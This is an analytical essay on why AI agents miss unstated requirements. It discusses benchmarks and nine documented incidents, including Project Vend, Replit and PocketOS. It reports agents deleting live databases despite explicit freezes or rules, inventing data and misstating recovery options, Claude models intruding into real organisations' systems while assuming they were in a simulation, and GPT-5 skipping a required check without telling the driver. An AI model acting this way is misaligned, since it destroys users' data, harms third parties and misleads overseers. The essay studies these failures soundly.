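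Suppose a customer asks for a site where people can search for stocks and generate reports. A model chatting freely tends to ask generic questions, but OntoAgent can ask how the search should work and what format the reports should take. In 101 website scenarios, it increased the share of unstated requirements uncovered by up to 33% over earlier methods, and improved a measure of questioning efficiency by 21%. However, OntoAgent builds its tree from documents whose writers also left out what they took for granted, the kind of omission Gordon and Van Durme described, so it may never ask about those things.

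### Writing the requirements down

Users can also state more of their requirements in advance, for example in a file of project instructions that the agent reads before every task. TiGanEval suggests how much this could help. When the instruction included all five requirements, the eight strongest models succeeded on 61% to 83% of tasks, compared with 3% to 28% on the first attempt with a partial instruction. These results are close to a best case, because whoever wrote the full instruction knew everything that mattered.

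Stating a general rule seems to work better than reporting an incident. When the simulated user complained about a consequence, such as a double charge, models met the underlying requirement on the next attempt in 45% of cases and on the attempt after that in another 15%. In the remaining 40%, they didn't meet it on either attempt, often because they fixed only the problem in the complaint. The same models met 84% of those requirements when the full instruction stated the rule.

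Each added instruction gives an agent more text to process at every step. In CAR-bench, the policies take up about 3,000 tokens and the tool descriptions another 10,000, while the model's own reasoning adds only 100 to 500 tokens per response. A ten-step task therefore involves processing about 30,000 tokens of policies, although developers can reduce this processing by caching them.

Agents don't reliably follow written rules either. One of CAR-bench's policies is to check the weather before opening the sunroof, and GPT-5 did so in some runs but not others. Even when requests were clear, GPT-5 succeeded in all three runs on only 66% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 80%. When Kirmayr and colleagues removed something a task needed, such as the weather tool, GPT-5 often carried on without telling the driver that it had skipped the check.

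Adding instructions can also make the useful ones less effective. In Jo's car wash experiments, a short prompt that always worked mostly failed when it was part of a much longer one. Instructions to look for hidden conditions can make a model apply conditions that aren't there, as happened with GPT-5.4 on CORE-100.

A user who tried to list every exception would soon have the same problem as Yudkowsky's wisher, but a language model doesn't need such a list. The rule "Check for another copy before deleting anything" covers the thesis, the wedding photographs and the tax return. A language model already has the concept of a copy, so the rule only has to prompt it to check, whereas the Outcome Pump had no such concept and couldn't have used the rule.

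## Documented agent failures and their causes

Benchmark designers know which unstated requirement each scenario contains, but after a real incident, investigators have to work out whether an unstated assumption was involved at all. Four questions help them do this.

1. Was the assumption stated anywhere? If the user's instructions or the product's documentation stated it, the agent didn't fail just because people leave such things unsaid.
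2. Does the model give it when asked? If so, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. The answer is weaker evidence if the question contains a hint, or if it comes after the damage, when the model can see what went wrong.
3. Could the agent have found evidence for it? Training text can't reveal which of a company's two databases is the live one, so the agent has to look.
4. Would another cause explain the behaviour as well? A model that training has rewarded for finishing tasks may carry on despite knowing better. The user may also have made a mistake, or a tool may have done more than anyone expected.

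### A shop that sold below cost

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It was told to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

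Claudius made errors that a shopkeeper would avoid. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers.

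The published instructions include the goal of making a profit but not the rules that follow from it, such as charging more than an item costs. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The employee had practically supplied the answer, so the exchange is weak evidence that Claudius would have thought of it alone. The return of the codes suggests that being shown the problem was not enough to change its behavior for long.

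Claudius also lacked a local fact about the cubes, namely their cost. It had a search tool but quoted prices without looking the cost up.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That would explain why Claude gave discounts and free items, but not why it failed to sell the Irn-Bru, since a sale would also have pleased the customer. Anthropic also blames missing tools and poor memory.

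The shop did better in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025), where Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran it. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and new instructions made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic counts these forced procedures among the most effective changes, which suggests that Claudius already knew how to price an item but needed to be prompted to do it. But the models, tools and instructions all changed at the same time, and customers were getting tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

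Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The generosity mostly shifted from discounts to other concessions, as we would expect if it came from training to be helpful.

Of the project's failures, a planned onion purchase is the one most likely to have come from missing knowledge. An engineer proposed fixing the price of a large January order in advance, and the chief executive drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and the agent cancelled the plan after a colleague mentioned it. Few shopkeepers would know this law. Nobody had asked the models about it beforehand, so they may have known about it but not thought of it.

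### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius claimed to have discussed restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

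Claudius's instructions included the sentence "You are a digital agent." Employees made the same point when they objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal only after it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person.

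Claudius probably didn't lack the relevant knowledge, since models usually say that they have no body. It may have repeated something true of the people who wrote its training text, as an assistant does when it refers to "our ancestors". Its instructions may have encouraged this, because they called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name and a "home office". But the instructions can't explain why the episode began that afternoon, and Anthropic doesn't know what triggered it.

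### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database. According to Dhaka Stream, the lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

Users often don't tell an agent to leave live data alone, but Lemkin did. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", a phrase that can hardly be read as covering only code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". He may have meant deleting data or inventing it, because the agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

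According to SFist (2025), the agent later cited the directive it had broken, "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and wrote that it had "panicked". It therefore probably had access to the directive when it deleted the database. Its claim of panic is poor evidence of why it did so, because a model can produce a plausible human excuse whether or not it is true.

The agent made a smaller error when it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He was able to restore it, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that includes database changes. The agent may have made this error because it lacked information about the feature, but it could have read the guide.

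Lemkin had stated the freeze explicitly, but only as an instruction that nothing enforced. He found no way to lock the project, and the agent broke the freeze again two days later. Replit also didn't cleanly separate test data from live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged both the deletion and the problem with the freeze. The lack of a lock and of clean data separation explains how the agent could do so much damage, but not why it ignored the instruction. Agents can follow written rules inconsistently, as GPT-5 did in CAR-bench.

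### Real systems that models took for simulated ones

Lemkin's agent ignored a true statement, but the models in four other incidents were given a false one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In seven runs across the four incidents, they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

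Believing the instructions was reasonable at first, but the models then came across evidence about whether the internet was real. Claude Mythos 5 clearly labelled this evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. For an internal research model, the figures were 31% and 66% while it was testing whether the internet was real.

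These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the bias, because the separate copies lacked the context of the exercise. Someone told that a fire alarm is a drill should give less weight to the siren. But Mythos 5 often took signs of a real system as further proof of an elaborate simulation, and it never systematically tested whether the system was real.

Anthropic then tested whether the mistaken assumption had caused the behaviour by editing the incident records and rerunning the models from the edited points. At one decision point, clearer evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as before. It reliably dropped its plan only when a line of output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated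 substitute in 22% of runs. The mistaken assumption therefore explains only part of what Mythos 5 did.

The research model depended more on the assumption that it was in a simulation. Near the end of its run, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When researchers reran it from that point, it always stopped if they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, and never if they inserted one that the internet was simulated. Pressure to finish also affected its behaviour. When new instructions allowed the model to end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

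Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. People take for granted that a real company hasn't agreed to an attack unless someone says so. Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had corrected itself similarly about the car wash. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced Opus 4.7's rate of engaging with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

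The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit the exercise, but the quit command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. It never questioned whether it had permission to enter other systems, and whenever it was asked, it said it did. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

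Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate separately.

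Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning. If training had rewarded it, it should have become more common as training went on, but its milder forms did not. Still, Anthropic had left some tasks designed to teach limits out of the training for Mythos 5's final version, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. A version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Training may therefore contribute to biased reasoning by rewarding stopping too little.

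Another possible cause is a default learned in training. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training tasks are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. Gemini 3 wrongly made a similar assumption about genuine news.

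### Two clean-ups that deleted live data

Coding agents have made simpler mistakes in ordinary work. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a course platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects. He had asked the agent to move a different website. It advised him to keep the site separate from the platform, but he put the site on the platform's infrastructure to save $5 to $10 a month.

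The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases and lists the ones it manages in a state file. The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started creating duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then gave the agent an archive containing the old state file to help it compare the duplicates with the original systems. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and decided that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Terraform then deleted the live platform, because the old file listed it.

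Fortune (2026) calls a setup mistake on the new laptop the root cause. That mistake created the duplicates, but by the time of the deletion the agent had the file listing the live systems. It had also explained earlier that Terraform was operating as if nothing existed, so it evidently understood what a state file does. The user had also stated the limit. The agent therefore had the information it needed but didn't use it. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands unchecked, and he didn't stop this one because the agent's reasoning looked logical to him too. Amazon, which hosted the database, restored it a day later.

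The other deletion, in April 2026, took nine seconds. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups.

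When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted rules against guessing and against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The rule about destructive commands mentioned only commands for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. A person would assume that it also covered deleting a database, and the agent later concluded the same.

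This confession shows that the model could apply the rules when asked. Crane treats it as proof that the agent knew the rules and ignored them, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers about its own actions depended on how the question was put. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note.

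The agent may not have known how Railway's volumes work across environments, but it could have consulted the documentation or asked Crane. Railway's design also made the mistake easy. The agent used an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses, and Crane did not know that the token also allowed deletions. Tom's Hardware reports that deletions through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through the interface that programs use took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that the company later recovered all the data.

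Newer models can make similar mistakes. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

### How many cases missing knowledge explains

Missing background knowledge is not the main cause of any of the nine incidents in the table. In five, the agent failed to apply something it knew or could recognise. The other four have another cause or an unidentified one.

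| Incident | Stated beforehand? | Did the model give it when asked? | Could the agent have found evidence? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vend: prices and discounts | Only the goal | Yes, with a hint | Yes | Not applied; training to be helpful |
| Vend: claiming a body | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Unknown |
| Replit | Yes | Yes, afterwards | Yes | Ignored an instruction that nothing enforced |
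| Claude Mythos 5 | No, the opposite | Yes, out of context | Yes | Recklessness and biased reasoning |
| Internal research model | No, the opposite | Yes, out of context | Yes | Not applied; pressure to finish |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Yes, when pressed | It hardly looked | Not applied; recklessness |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No | Some | No working way to stop |
| Grigorev's course platform | Yes | Nobody asked | Yes | Not applied; too little checking |
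| PocketOS | As a general rule | Yes, afterwards | Yes | Not applied; few safeguards |

Some of these cases could reasonably go in another group. For example, Mythos 5 also failed to apply what it could recognise, but better evidence hardly changed what it did. Missing knowledge may explain smaller errors, such as the onion contract and the Replit agent's claim about rollback. It might also explain the case in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another. An agent might make this mistake because it didn't know that deleting through a link can remove the original files, or because it knew but didn't check.

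These incidents are also a biased sample. People report dramatic failures such as a deleted database, but rarely write about an agent that asked before deleting a folder. An agent that breaks a rule and then recites it also makes a better story than one that never knew the rule. Users may not notice errors caused by missing knowledge, such as slightly wrong advice about another country's customs, so the absence of clear cases here doesn't mean that such errors are rare.

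The sample is also weak evidence of which models are worse. Eight of the nine incidents involved Claude, but six of those come from Anthropic's own publications. Secondary accounts can get the cause wrong. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task", whereas Crane describes an agent that went beyond its task to fix a login problem.

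A systematic search of agents' records would avoid some of this bias. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 records missed one of the four cybersecurity incidents. A later scan of about 481 million found all four and no others as severe. But that scan looked for signs of internet access, so it doesn't measure how often agents underprice a product or delete the wrong file.
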